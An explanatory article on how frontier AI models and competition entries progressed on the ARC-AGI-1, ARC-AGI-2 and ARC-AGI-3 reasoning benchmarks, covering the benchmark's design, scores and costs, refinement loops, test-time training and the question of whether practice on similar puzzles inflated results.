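# Frontier model performance on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

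## What does ARC-AGI measure, and what happened on its first version?

ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. Each puzzle follows its own rule, which the test-taker must work out from a few examples. The tests are meant to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The AI researcher François Chollet released the first version in 2019. In 2024 he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds the tests, verifies the scores of commercial models and runs a yearly competition. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3, which uses small games, followed in March 2026.

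On all three versions of ARC-AGI, the leading models at first scored close to zero, and their successors later scored close to the maximum. This took more than five years on ARC-AGI-1, less than two on ARC-AGI-2, and less than one on ARC-AGI-3, at least in one of its two official test setups. The early low scores may have shown a real gap in what the models could do, or only that the models happened to be bad at this kind of puzzle. To decide which, we need to know what Chollet meant the test to measure.

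### Intelligence as efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that accompanied the first puzzles, Chollet objected that researchers measured skill at particular tasks. With enough training data or knowledge built in by hand, a system can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, and its score is then a poor guide to how it would do at a different one. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns instead. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* repeats his definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what a system knows about a kind of task before it starts, experience is the relevant new information it then receives, and generalization difficulty is roughly how far the task lies from anything it has met. If two systems end up equally good at a game, but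 one needed ten thousand practice rounds and the other needed ten, they would get the same score on a test of skill. By Chollet's definition, the second is more intelligent, provided it did not start out knowing more about the game.

The proposal draws on psychology's distinction between crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to reason through a new kind of problem. ARC-AGI is meant to measure fluid intelligence. A chess master uses crystallized intelligence to recall an opening, and fluid intelligence to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by watching a few moves.

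*PotARCin* (2026), a study that revisits the first version of the test, explains how the definition applies to a single puzzle. The examples are the experience, and the rule the solver infers from them is the skill. Nothing has to carry over from one puzzle to the next, so "learning" here happens within one task, in minutes.

The score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which is meant to reflect learning efficiency indirectly. The reasoning is that if a puzzle offers three examples and needs almost no background knowledge, whoever solves it must have learned quickly. This holds only if the solver has not already practised on large numbers of similar puzzles, and much of the later dispute about ARC-AGI is about whether solvers still meet that condition.

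### The puzzles

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the format that ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share. Each task shows the test-taker a few pairs of grids, typically three, with an input grid and an output grid in each pair. Grids are no larger than 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker must then produce the output grid for a new input grid, with the height, width and every cell correct. There is no partial credit, but the test-taker gets two attempts.

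Here is an invented puzzle of about the easiest kind. In the first example, the input is a black four-by-four grid with a red cell in the top left corner and a grey bar, two cells long, in the second row. In the output, the bar is red and on the bottom row, and the corner cell is black. In the second example, the grid is six by six, the corner cell is green, and a grey two-by-two square sits in the second and third rows. In the output, the square has dropped three rows to the bottom and turned green. The rule is that the shape falls as far as it can and takes the colour of the corner cell, which disappears. The first example would also fit the rule "move the grey shape down two rows and paint it red", but the second does not. The test input is seven rows high and five columns wide, with a yellow corner cell and a grey L. The right answer is a black grid of the same size containing only a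 yellow L, which stands on the bottom row in its original columns.

People bring assumptions to these puzzles without noticing. They see a patch of touching cells as one object, treat it as the same object after it moves, and expect things without support to fall. Chollet calls such notions core knowledge priors, after the work of the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. They cover objects, simple geometry, small numbers and the idea that some things pursue goals, and children typically have them before the age of four. The puzzles are meant to require no other knowledge, because a test that relied on English or any other part of culture would partly measure exposure to it. Chollet uses this restriction to make the comparison between people and machines fairer. They still don't face quite the same task, because a language model receives the grid as rows of numbers, one number per colour, while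 a person sees a picture.

### How the foundation tests a model

ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are public: 400 easy training tasks, which introduce the format and the priors, and 400 harder evaluation tasks. Another 100 form the private set, which the organisers use only for the competition, where entries run offline. Commercial models run on their makers' servers, so ARC Prize has to send them the tasks to test them. It added the remaining 100 hidden tasks, the semi-private set, for this purpose in mid-2024. The set is called semi-private because companies must agree to keep no data from the test, but some leakage over time is still possible, according to ARC Prize's testing policy.

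Scores can differ a good deal between task sets. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that when the foundation re-ran the winning program of the 2020 competition, it got 39% on the public evaluation tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. Part of that gap is probably overfitting, because the program's author had tuned it to puzzles he could see, and part is because the public tasks are easier. Scores on the private set are also open to doubt. Four competitions used the same 100 tasks, and over the years the organisers returned some 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a tiny amount about the hidden puzzles.

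The results include two kinds of language model. A base model answers without an extended chain of reasoning. A reasoning model is trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try an idea, drop it if it fails on the second example, and try another. Most reasoning models have settings that limit how long they reason, and longer reasoning usually costs more.

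A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its history and passes on its answers or moves. The official tests on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use hardly any harness. The model gets the task and returns a grid, without web search or the ability to run code. Outsiders have built far more elaborate harnesses, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists the resulting scores in a separate leaderboard category. This is sensible, because a harness that lets a model try again and check its work can raise the score a great deal. More computing can too, so strictly speaking a score describes the combination of model, harness and amount of computing.

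### From 2020 to the 2024 competition

The first competition took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks. The winning program searched through a vast number of combinations of hand-written grid operations and kept those that turned every example input into its output. No entry based on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, scored above 1%. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, scored 0% on the public tasks.

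A later analysis of the 2020 entries found that the teams had together solved 49% of the private tasks, nearly all by some variant of brute-force search. *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* notes that combining just the top two methods was enough to solve 31%. So perhaps half of ARC-AGI-1 could be solved by a method that has little to do with efficient learning, and Chollet and his colleagues came to count this among the test's main flaws.

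The other half remained difficult. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that base models grew by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024. Over those years, the best score by any method rose only to about 34%. The models themselves did much worse, although they could write working software and pass professional exams. On the semi-private set in 2024, with a plain prompt and a single try, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5%, Google's Gemini 1.5 scored 4.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14%.

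Chollet's explanation was that a base model stores an enormous number of patterns, fetches the one that best fits the prompt, and applies it. If every puzzle is unique, the model has nothing suitable to fetch. In their report on the 2024 competition, Chollet and colleagues went further and took the flat scores as evidence that progress towards general intelligence had stalled.

In an entry from the same year, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of small Python programs for each puzzle. His harness ran them on the examples, sent the most promising failures back for repair, and kept whatever worked. This scored 43% on the semi-private set, compared with 5% when the same model had to answer directly. GPT-4o evidently had most of the knowledge the puzzles required but lacked a way to combine it, test the result and try again, which Greenblatt's harness supplied. This fits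 Chollet's account of what base models were missing, but it also suggests that the missing part might be smaller than the 5% score implied.

In June 2024 Chollet and Knoop launched a much larger competition, with $600,000 for the first team to reach 85%. It drew 1,430 teams, whose programs had twelve hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access, to solve the 100 private tasks. Nobody reached 85%. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but could not win because it chose not to publish its code. The first-place prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%.

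Both teams used test-time training. Developers normally keep a model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) fixed once training ends. In test-time training, the program makes many altered copies of each new puzzle's example pairs and briefly trains the model on them. This produces a slightly different model for every puzzle, which then predicts the answer grid. The ARChitects also checked answers by altering the puzzle in various ways and favouring answers that stayed stable under the changes.

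The foundation also kept a leaderboard for systems with internet access and a budget of up to $10,000, about a thousand times what a competition entry could use. The best score there was 53.6%, practically the same as in the competition. From this, the organisers concluded in their report that ideas mattered more than computing power and that massive computing might not be necessary to beat the test, but a serious counterexample appeared within weeks.

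### The o3 result

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI presented o3, a then-unreleased reasoning model. The foundation had tested a preview of it on the semi-private set, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the results for two settings. o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which used about 172 times as much compute. An earlier OpenAI reasoning model, o1-preview, had scored 18%.

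The larger run used 5.7 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) on 100 puzzles. Its cost is uncertain because o3 had no price yet. The foundation has revised its figures twice and now gives $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger, while the paper on ARC-AGI-2 gives $200 and $20,000 for the same runs. The foundation estimates that a person would do a puzzle for about $5. Only the smaller run, which scored 75.7%, fell within the leaderboard's spending limit.

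Chollet had argued for years that language models could not adapt to tasks they had never met, but he took this result as proof that o3 could. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," he wrote. He denied that the result came from brute force, since no amount of computing would have let GPT-4 match it. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning, each of which works like a small program in plain language, and picks a good one with the help of some evaluating model. This would let it recombine what it knows into something new, which base models could not do. He said this was speculation, as OpenAI had not explained how the model worked.

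He was equally definite that passing ARC-AGI-1 was not the same as having general intelligence, and he did not think o3 had it. The model still failed some puzzles that people find easy, including about 9% of the public evaluation tasks even in the expensive setting. He expected o3 to score perhaps below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, which was then in preparation. He proposed that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can think up tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

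OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The training set is meant to teach the format, and the hidden puzzles were different. OpenAI staff said that those 300 puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training material. But the foundation had no version without that training to compare, and Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, objected that without one, nobody could fairly compare o3's score with a person's. This limited objection seems right, since a person can do these puzzles without having seen 300 others, and nobody had measured how much the 300 had helped o3.

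The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored well below the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model often returned no answer. OpenAI said that it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI, but it was also a different model, tuned for use in products and with less compute available for each answer, so it is unclear which of these changes lowered the score. The result does show that a reasoning model without direct training on the puzzles could solve about half of them, roughly ten times as many as GPT-4o had a year earlier. Base models never caught up, and ARC Prize still described their results on ARC-AGI-1 as poor in March 2026.

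### Near the ceiling

Reasoning models soon passed the preview's score at much lower prices. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, list OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% for $11.64 per puzzle and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.0% for $1.88. They calculate that the cost fell 390-fold in a year, mostly because fewer attempts were run in parallel. However, that comparison starts from o3's most expensive run. Compared with the $26 run, GPT-5.2 Pro cost roughly half as much and scored 15 points higher.

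By November 2026 the top scores had stopped rising. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries since June that scored exactly 98.5%, all from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5% in June, Fable 5.1 scored 97.5% in September, and Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% in November. On a set of 100 puzzles, that difference is one puzzle, which is too small to mean anything. The test can no longer separate the best systems from one another, which researchers call saturation. It does still separate weaker systems, as in October 2026, when Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 22.7%.

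## Why were ARC-AGI-2 scores so low, and how did they pass 95%?

Chollet and his colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021, three years before o3's result on the first version. They mainly wanted puzzles that brute-force search could not solve. Reasoning models arrived before the benchmark's release on March 24, 2025, and the team wrote new puzzles based on what those models got wrong, keeping the format of the first version.

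### What changed in the puzzles

Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take only one or two steps of reasoning, according to Vahdati and colleagues. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and more ideas to combine, and they take people longer. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average time of about 5 minutes for ARC-AGI-2, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, while the 2025 report by Chollet and colleagues gives 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

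The difficulty comes from how the puzzles combine ideas that are individually no more advanced than before. Some puzzles apply several rules at once. In one public example, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole that has its shape. Others apply a rule repeatedly, so that each step depends on the one before. In one of these, the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on where the previous one ended up. In other puzzles, the rule depends on context. For example, the solver stacks shapes against the left or right side of the grid, depending on the colour of their outline.

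The remaining kind uses symbols, objects that stand for something the solver has to infer. In a simplified version of one public puzzle, with invented colours, the first input grid has three rectangles along the top: a blue one with one hole, a green one with two and a red one with three. Below them are five grey shapes with ragged outlines, each with one, two or three holes. In the output, the rectangles are unchanged, and each grey shape has the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. The second example has a yellow rectangle with one hole and a blue one with two, so the grey shapes with one hole turn yellow instead of blue.

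A person solving this task first notices that the rectangles don't change between input and output, and guesses that they are a clue. The person then looks for what links a rectangle to a grey shape. It could be size, left-to-right position or the number of holes, but only the number of holes fits every shape. The second example rules out the shortcut "one hole means blue", because there one hole means yellow. The solver therefore has to look up the colours in each grid's own rectangles. The colours change again in the test input, so the solver reads them afresh, counts the holes in each grey shape and paints it the matching colour.

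Combining rules also makes brute-force search much harder. If a program knows 100 basic grid operations, it can check all the one-step rules in 100 tries and all the two-step rules in 10,000, but five-step rules take 10 billion. As a precaution, the designers also removed from the test sets every puzzle that any team had solved in the 2020 competition. Partly because of this removal, the program that won that year scored only 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 17% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1.

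ARC-AGI-2 has three test sets of 120 puzzles each: public, semi-private and private. In ARC-AGI-1, the public set was easier than the hidden ones. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues used results from more than 400 human participants to balance the three sets. They expect a system's scores on the sets to differ by less than one percentage point, as long as it has not overfitted to the public puzzles. A commercial model's semi-private score is therefore roughly comparable with a competition entry's private score.

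### The first scores

In its launch announcement, ARC Prize (2025) reported scores of 0% for base models such as GPT-4.5, 0.3% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and 3% for the ARChitects' winning entry from 2024. It could not yet run the o3 preview on the new test, but estimated a score of 4% for the cheaper setting from old puzzles carried over to the new version. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported semi-private scores for models then on sale, including 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 at medium effort, 2.4% for its smaller o4-mini and 0.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. At medium effort, o3 had solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1.

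They advised readers to treat any score below 5% as noise. At high effort, o3-mini, another small OpenAI model, scored 0.0% in the March announcement and 3.0% in the May report, a difference of three or four correct answers on 120 puzzles.

The foundation offered two explanations for the low scores, one of which was that the models were weak at particular skills. According to Chollet and colleagues, reasoning models could consistently solve puzzles with one or very few rules, but struggled when several rules interacted. When rules depended on context, the models focused on surface patterns. On the puzzle with the rectangles, they checked for symmetry and mirroring and noticed which elements connected, but did not treat the rectangles as having a meaning. The launch announcement illustrates each of these failures with one puzzle, so it is hard to tell from it how common each was.

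The other explanation was that reasoning models improve too slowly with more computing. Their scores tend to rise log-linearly, meaning that each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly the same number of points. Chollet and colleagues argued that this would not be enough to beat ARC-AGI-2 without new algorithms. They thought the o3 preview might go from 4% at $200 per puzzle to between 15% and 20% at thousands of dollars. If we generously count that as 16 points for a tenfold increase in cost, reaching 85% would take about four more tenfold increases, or around $20 million per puzzle.

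Another possible explanation is that the models could do each step of these puzzles, but not reliably enough to finish a whole puzzle. A nearly correct grid gets no credit, so the chance of failure grows with each step. A model that gets each step right 73% of the time would solve 53% of two-step puzzles and 3% of eleven-step puzzles, which match o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Raising the accuracy per step to 97.7% would raise the score on eleven-step puzzles to 77%, and 99.6% would raise it to 96%. These figures are only illustrative, because the step counts are invented and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake.

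This account does not fit everything the foundation observed. A model that looks for symmetry when it should be reading a key never found the rule, so a slip in a later step does not explain its failure. Still, a model can have considerable partial ability and score near zero, and in that case fairly small gains in reliability can raise its score very steeply.

### From 3% to 95.8%

The first scores above the noise threshold came within weeks. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, published about six months after the o3 preview, lists Claude Opus 4 at 8.6% and o3 (high effort) at 6.5%. ARC Prize still called the test "completely unsolved" and took the uniformly poor results as a strong sign that all reasoning models shared the same limitations.

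Scores had risen by December 2025. In its review of that year's competition, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model, at 37.6%, and the start-up Poetiq's harness for Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 54%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 50% soon afterwards. For later months, IntuitionLabs, which compiles scores from other sources, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 69–75%, GPT-5.4 Pro at 83.3% in March 2026, and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons for longer, at 84.6%. It also lists two outside harnesses above 95%. Those two scores are probably for the public puzzles, the only ones outside developers can run themselves.

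ARC Prize's results list gives dated scores from June 2026 on. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on June 9, and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% a month later. GPT-6 reached exactly 95.0% in September, and GPT-6.2 passed 95% in November with a score of 95.8%. The table shows the main steps, with costs where ARC Prize reported them.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | — | semi-private |
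| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 | semi-private |
| December 2025 | NVARC, competition entry | 24.0% | $0.20 | private |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | semi-private |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | semi-private |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | — | semi-private |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 | semi-private |
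| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | — | semi-private |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | — | semi-private |

On a set of 120 puzzles, 95.8% is 115 correct answers and 95.0% is 114. The best models from Google and Anthropic were at 94.2% and 93.8% in November, so the leading companies were within about three puzzles of one another. By then, about 20 months after its release, ARC-AGI-2 was also close to saturation.

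The cost per puzzle also fell as scores rose. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 61.4% of the semi-private puzzles at four cents each. Eight months earlier, Poetiq's harness had cost nearly 800 times as much per puzzle and scored lower. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* describes the cost per puzzle as negligible even for GPT-5.6, one of the highest-scoring models. The foundation was right that nobody would reach 85% by spending more on o3. Developers reached it with better models and better ways of using them, at lower prices than the 2025 estimates had suggested.

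### Longer reasoning

Nearly all of these are reasoning models, and part of the rise came from making their chains of reasoning longer or better. ARC Prize's June 2025 comparison distinguishes three techniques. The simplest is to let the model write for longer. Each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so a well-trained model can detect that its reasoning is making no progress. Developers can also try to assemble a better chain step by step, for instance by using a separate model to grade possible next steps and backtracking from the poor ones. Companies have not disclosed how much they do this. Finally, developers can run many complete chains in parallel and choose the most common answer.

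All three cost more, and the extra reasoning is not always necessary. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model room to explore and check. They quote Claude Opus 4.5 writing partway through a puzzle that its current solution might not satisfy the constraints and that it had to look again at the arrangement of boxes.

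DeepSeek's model scored higher with more reasoning effort, rising from 46.0% at low effort to 56.0% at high effort and 61.4% at maximum effort. But it failed some public puzzles at maximum effort that it had solved at high effort. Spending more does not guarantee a higher score. In the June 2025 comparison, o3-pro, a version of o3 that uses more computing, cost nine times as much per puzzle as o3 at high effort but scored 4.9%, compared with o3's 6.5%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model's score typically levels off as its reasoning time increases.

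Longer reasoning probably accounts for only a modest part of the rise. DeepSeek's cheap model, on its lowest setting, beat 37.6%, the best verified score of any plain commercial model at the start of December 2025, before GPT-5.2 came out. Whatever changed in those eight months, the newer models achieved much more per token. Chollet and colleagues thought that how well a model reasons depends on how much it knows about the kind of problem, and they suspected that by late 2025 companies' training data contained many ARC-style puzzles.

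### Refinement loops

A refinement loop repeatedly proposes a solution to one puzzle, checks it against the examples and improves it. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 entry, which had GPT-4o write and repair thousands of small programs, was an early case. By the end of 2025 such loops were so common that the foundation called them the year's central theme.

For a single puzzle, the process goes roughly like this:

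1. The harness shows the model the example pairs and asks for many candidate rules, each written as a short program or as instructions in plain language.
2. It applies each candidate to the example inputs and compares the results with the known outputs.
3. It gives the model the more promising candidates, along with what they got wrong, and asks for better versions.
4. It repeats this until a rule reproduces every example, and then applies that rule to the test input.

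Two prize-winning papers from 2025 show the main variants. Jeremy Berman's system evolves rules written in plain English, which suits ideas that are easy to describe but hard to program. E. Pang's system writes Python and builds a library of reusable code as it goes, so that later programs can be shorter and easier to find. A third team, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, trained a language model on its own past searches, which made it better at proposing programs in later ones. Their system reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

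Loops work well here because proposed rules can be tested quickly and exactly against the examples. If a model proposes that the grey shapes take their colour from the nearest rectangle, the harness can show in a fraction of a second that this rule fails on the first example. In many other kinds of work, half-finished answers are harder to check.

Poetiq's result gives a fairly clean measure of what a loop can add, because the underlying model stayed the same. Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31% of the puzzles at $0.81 each, and with Poetiq's loop it solved 54% at $31 each. So the model could solve almost a quarter of the test's puzzles only when the loop made it check its ideas and try again. Poetiq itself reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at around $60 per puzzle.

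This is evidence against a strong reading of the early scores, that models could not combine rules at all. But a loop can only select among ideas the model generates. If none of them treats the rectangles as a key, thousands of attempts at symmetry will not help. A rule can also fit all the examples and still be wrong, because two or three examples often leave more than one possibility open. Chollet and colleagues said that refinement works reliably only where the model has enough knowledge of the field and the task provides some way to check an answer.

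They also expected companies to move such loops inside their products, where users would not see them. That may well have happened. By the summer of 2026, commercial models without any outside harness scored far above Poetiq's 54%. But the companies could equally have trained the models to do the checking within their own chains of reasoning, and we can't tell which from the scores.

### Test-time training on synthetic puzzles

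Entrants in the yearly competition cannot use the large commercial models because their programs have to run without internet access. In 2025, each entry had twelve hours on four graphics processors to solve 240 hidden puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. A complete run used about $50 worth of computing. None of the 1,455 teams came near the 85% needed for the $700,000 Grand Prize.

The winning team, NVARC, consisted of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA. NVIDIA describes their system as a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small for a language model. NVIDIA says the system scored 24.03% on the competition's public leaderboard, while ARC Prize reports the same figure for the private set.

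NVARC built on the test-time training that the ARChitects had used to win in 2024. Before the competition, the team trained its model on a large number of synthetic puzzles it had generated, so that the model had already learned the format and many typical transformations. At test time, the program trained the model further on each hidden puzzle's examples. Rotating the grids or swapping two colours can turn three example pairs into hundreds, and by the end of this training the model's weights in effect encode a guess at the rule. NVARC combined this model's answers with those of a much smaller network of a different design.

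The ARChitects' own 2024 program had scored only 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, far less than the newer system. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the synthetic puzzles, since the 2025 rules also allowed twice as much computing and the team had improved the method in other ways. Practice on such puzzles still affects how we interpret the score, because it counts as experience in Chollet's definition of intelligence.

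The ARChitects came second with 16.53%, using a new model. Their previous model wrote the output grid cell by cell in order, as ordinary language models do, and could not go back to correct an early mistake. The new one starts with hidden cells and fills them in over several rounds, and it can revise the whole grid as it goes. MindsAI, which had the highest score in 2024, came third with 12.64%, using a more elaborate version of its test-time training.

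### Very small networks

Unlike the large companies, several researchers studied how little a system needs. The best-known example is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which won the 2025 prize for best paper. It has seven million parameters, less than 1/500 as many as NVARC's model, and was not trained on text. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The network works with the puzzle, its current answer and a block of numbers that serves as scratch paper. It starts from a poor answer. In each of up to 16 rounds, it reads all three and rewrites the scratch paper several times, then uses it to write a better answer. Because the network reuses the same small set of weights each time, it can carry out a long computation without being large. During training, it learns from its errors in every round, so it learns to improve an answer as well as produce one.

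CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and A. Gu, has only 76,000 parameters and no prior training. For each puzzle, it starts with a randomly initialized network and trains it on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card. If a puzzle's outputs follow a rule, listing the inputs and stating the rule gives a shorter description than listing every cell of every grid. So CompressARC searches for the network that gives the shortest description of the puzzle, and reads the missing output from it. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

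The Tiny Recursive Model's results may not be due to its recursive design. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the standard design behind language models, from scratch in an hour and a half. It learned from the public training puzzles and the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the Tiny Recursive Model, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. All three systems learn from the examples of the puzzles they are about to solve.

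Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program that uses no neural networks. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for things like objects. It solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), using about 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. The benchmark's designers had therefore not entirely shut out search, though this search was much better guided than the ones from 2020. When Case and Danger combined their program with NVARC's, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that the two programs were solving partly different puzzles.

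Most of these ARC-AGI-2 scores are near or below the threshold at which the foundation begins to take them seriously. The results are more informative about ARC-AGI-1, where a system trained without any text can solve nearly half the puzzles. Moving to puzzles that combine rules lowered such systems' scores about as much as it had lowered o3's, and in 2025 only larger models scored much higher.

### The 2026 competition

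In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching 85% accuracy on puzzles in this format had become mainly a matter of engineering, but that doing so efficiently still depended on basic science and new ideas. That year's competition tested the claim about efficiency, because entries had to combine high accuracy with a small budget. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, it was the last official contest to use ARC-AGI-2, so the Grand Prize would go to the top score even if nobody reached the target.

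Four teams passed 85%. The foundation announced the results on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set. Tufa Labs came second. *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) confirms the score and calls the win the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The four teams shared a further $150,000, and all the winning programs are open source.

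This competition and its ARC-AGI-3 counterpart together received 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams, compared with 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams a year before. Small models had also improved. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above the winning score of NVARC's far larger model in 2025.

Chen's score is a few points below GPT-6.2's 95.8%, but in some ways it is stronger. The private puzzles have never left the foundation's control, while companies' servers have processed the semi-private ones many times. The program also ran offline, and the foundation says competition entries have a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. That is far less than Poetiq spent per puzzle to score 54% a year earlier, and less than the $2 to $5 that the foundation considers a realistic minimum for paying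 a person.

If efficiency means cost per puzzle, entrants closed most of the gap within a year of the foundation's assessment. But Chollet defines efficiency in terms of experience, and the competition budget covers only about the final twelve hours. A program that is cheap to run may have been trained beforehand on any number of similar puzzles.

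## Did the models learn to reason, or learn the test?

The same doubt applies to commercial models. ARC Prize believes that their high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 come partly from training on similar puzzles. In its review of the 2025 competition, it said it could not tell whether companies had done this deliberately and was unsure how much it had helped. If it helped a lot, the scores are weaker evidence of reasoning than they appear.

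### How practice could raise the scores

Hidden test sets protect against classic overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. But the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method that would also raise scores on puzzles the model has never seen.

The developer first needs a supply of puzzles. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège et al., 2026) describes a generator that can make thousands. Each puzzle is a short program with three parts: a layout that draws the scene, a selector that picks out some of the objects, and an action that changes them. For example, the layout might draw a yellow frame with red cells scattered around and inside it, the selector might pick the cells inside the frame, and the action might paint them green. Changing the selector to pick the cells above the frame makes a different puzzle. The paper also lists several older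 public generators, including one that covers all 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. A developer could also ask a language model to invent puzzles.

The model then tries to solve each puzzle and writes out its reasoning. A program checks each answer against the correct grid, which the generator has already computed. The developer discards the chains of reasoning that led to wrong grids and trains the model on the rest, which makes it more likely to reason in the ways that worked. The improved model then gets a new batch of puzzles, including some it would have failed before. According to the foundation, this loop can run over millions of puzzles.

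For example, a model that had practised on a few hundred puzzles with various kinds of keys would probably look for a key routinely. In 2025, models failed to look for one in the puzzle with the coloured rectangles.

A hidden test set does not prevent models from learning the test if its puzzles come from the same distribution as the public ones, meaning that the same kinds of puzzle appear about equally often in both. A developer who imitates the public puzzles then also imitates the hidden ones, just as a pupil who has practised a thousand two-digit multiplications can work out 47 × 83 in an exam without having seen it before. The foundation concluded that hidden sets must from now on differ in kind from anything public, and designed the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 that way.

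An experiment by Mondorf and colleagues shows how much practice can do without general ability. They trained a network with 18 million parameters from scratch on 1,600 generated puzzles, with three examples of each rule, and it solved 17.6% of new test inputs. With 24 examples of each rule, it solved 77.4%, more than any of the eight much larger reasoning models in the study. The extra examples followed exactly the same rules as the test, whereas the loop can only provide similar rules, so it should help less.

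The foundation connects this to a broader claim that a reasoning model's ability depends on its knowledge. It argues that models can reliably automate a field if they have been exposed to enough of it and a program can check the answers exactly. Chollet and colleagues cite the models' success in mathematics and programming contests as support, and say that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way. The contest results show that models do well where both conditions hold, but not that they fail elsewhere. The contrast with people also seems overstated, since most people reason better about things they know well.

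### The colour code

The foundation's evidence that models are familiar with these puzzles comes from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received each grid as rows of digits, and the prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. Its reasoning nevertheless included the lines "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC-AGI's displays use those colours for 3 and 6. The digits themselves don't suggest these colours, so the model must have recognised the format and used a colour code learned in training.

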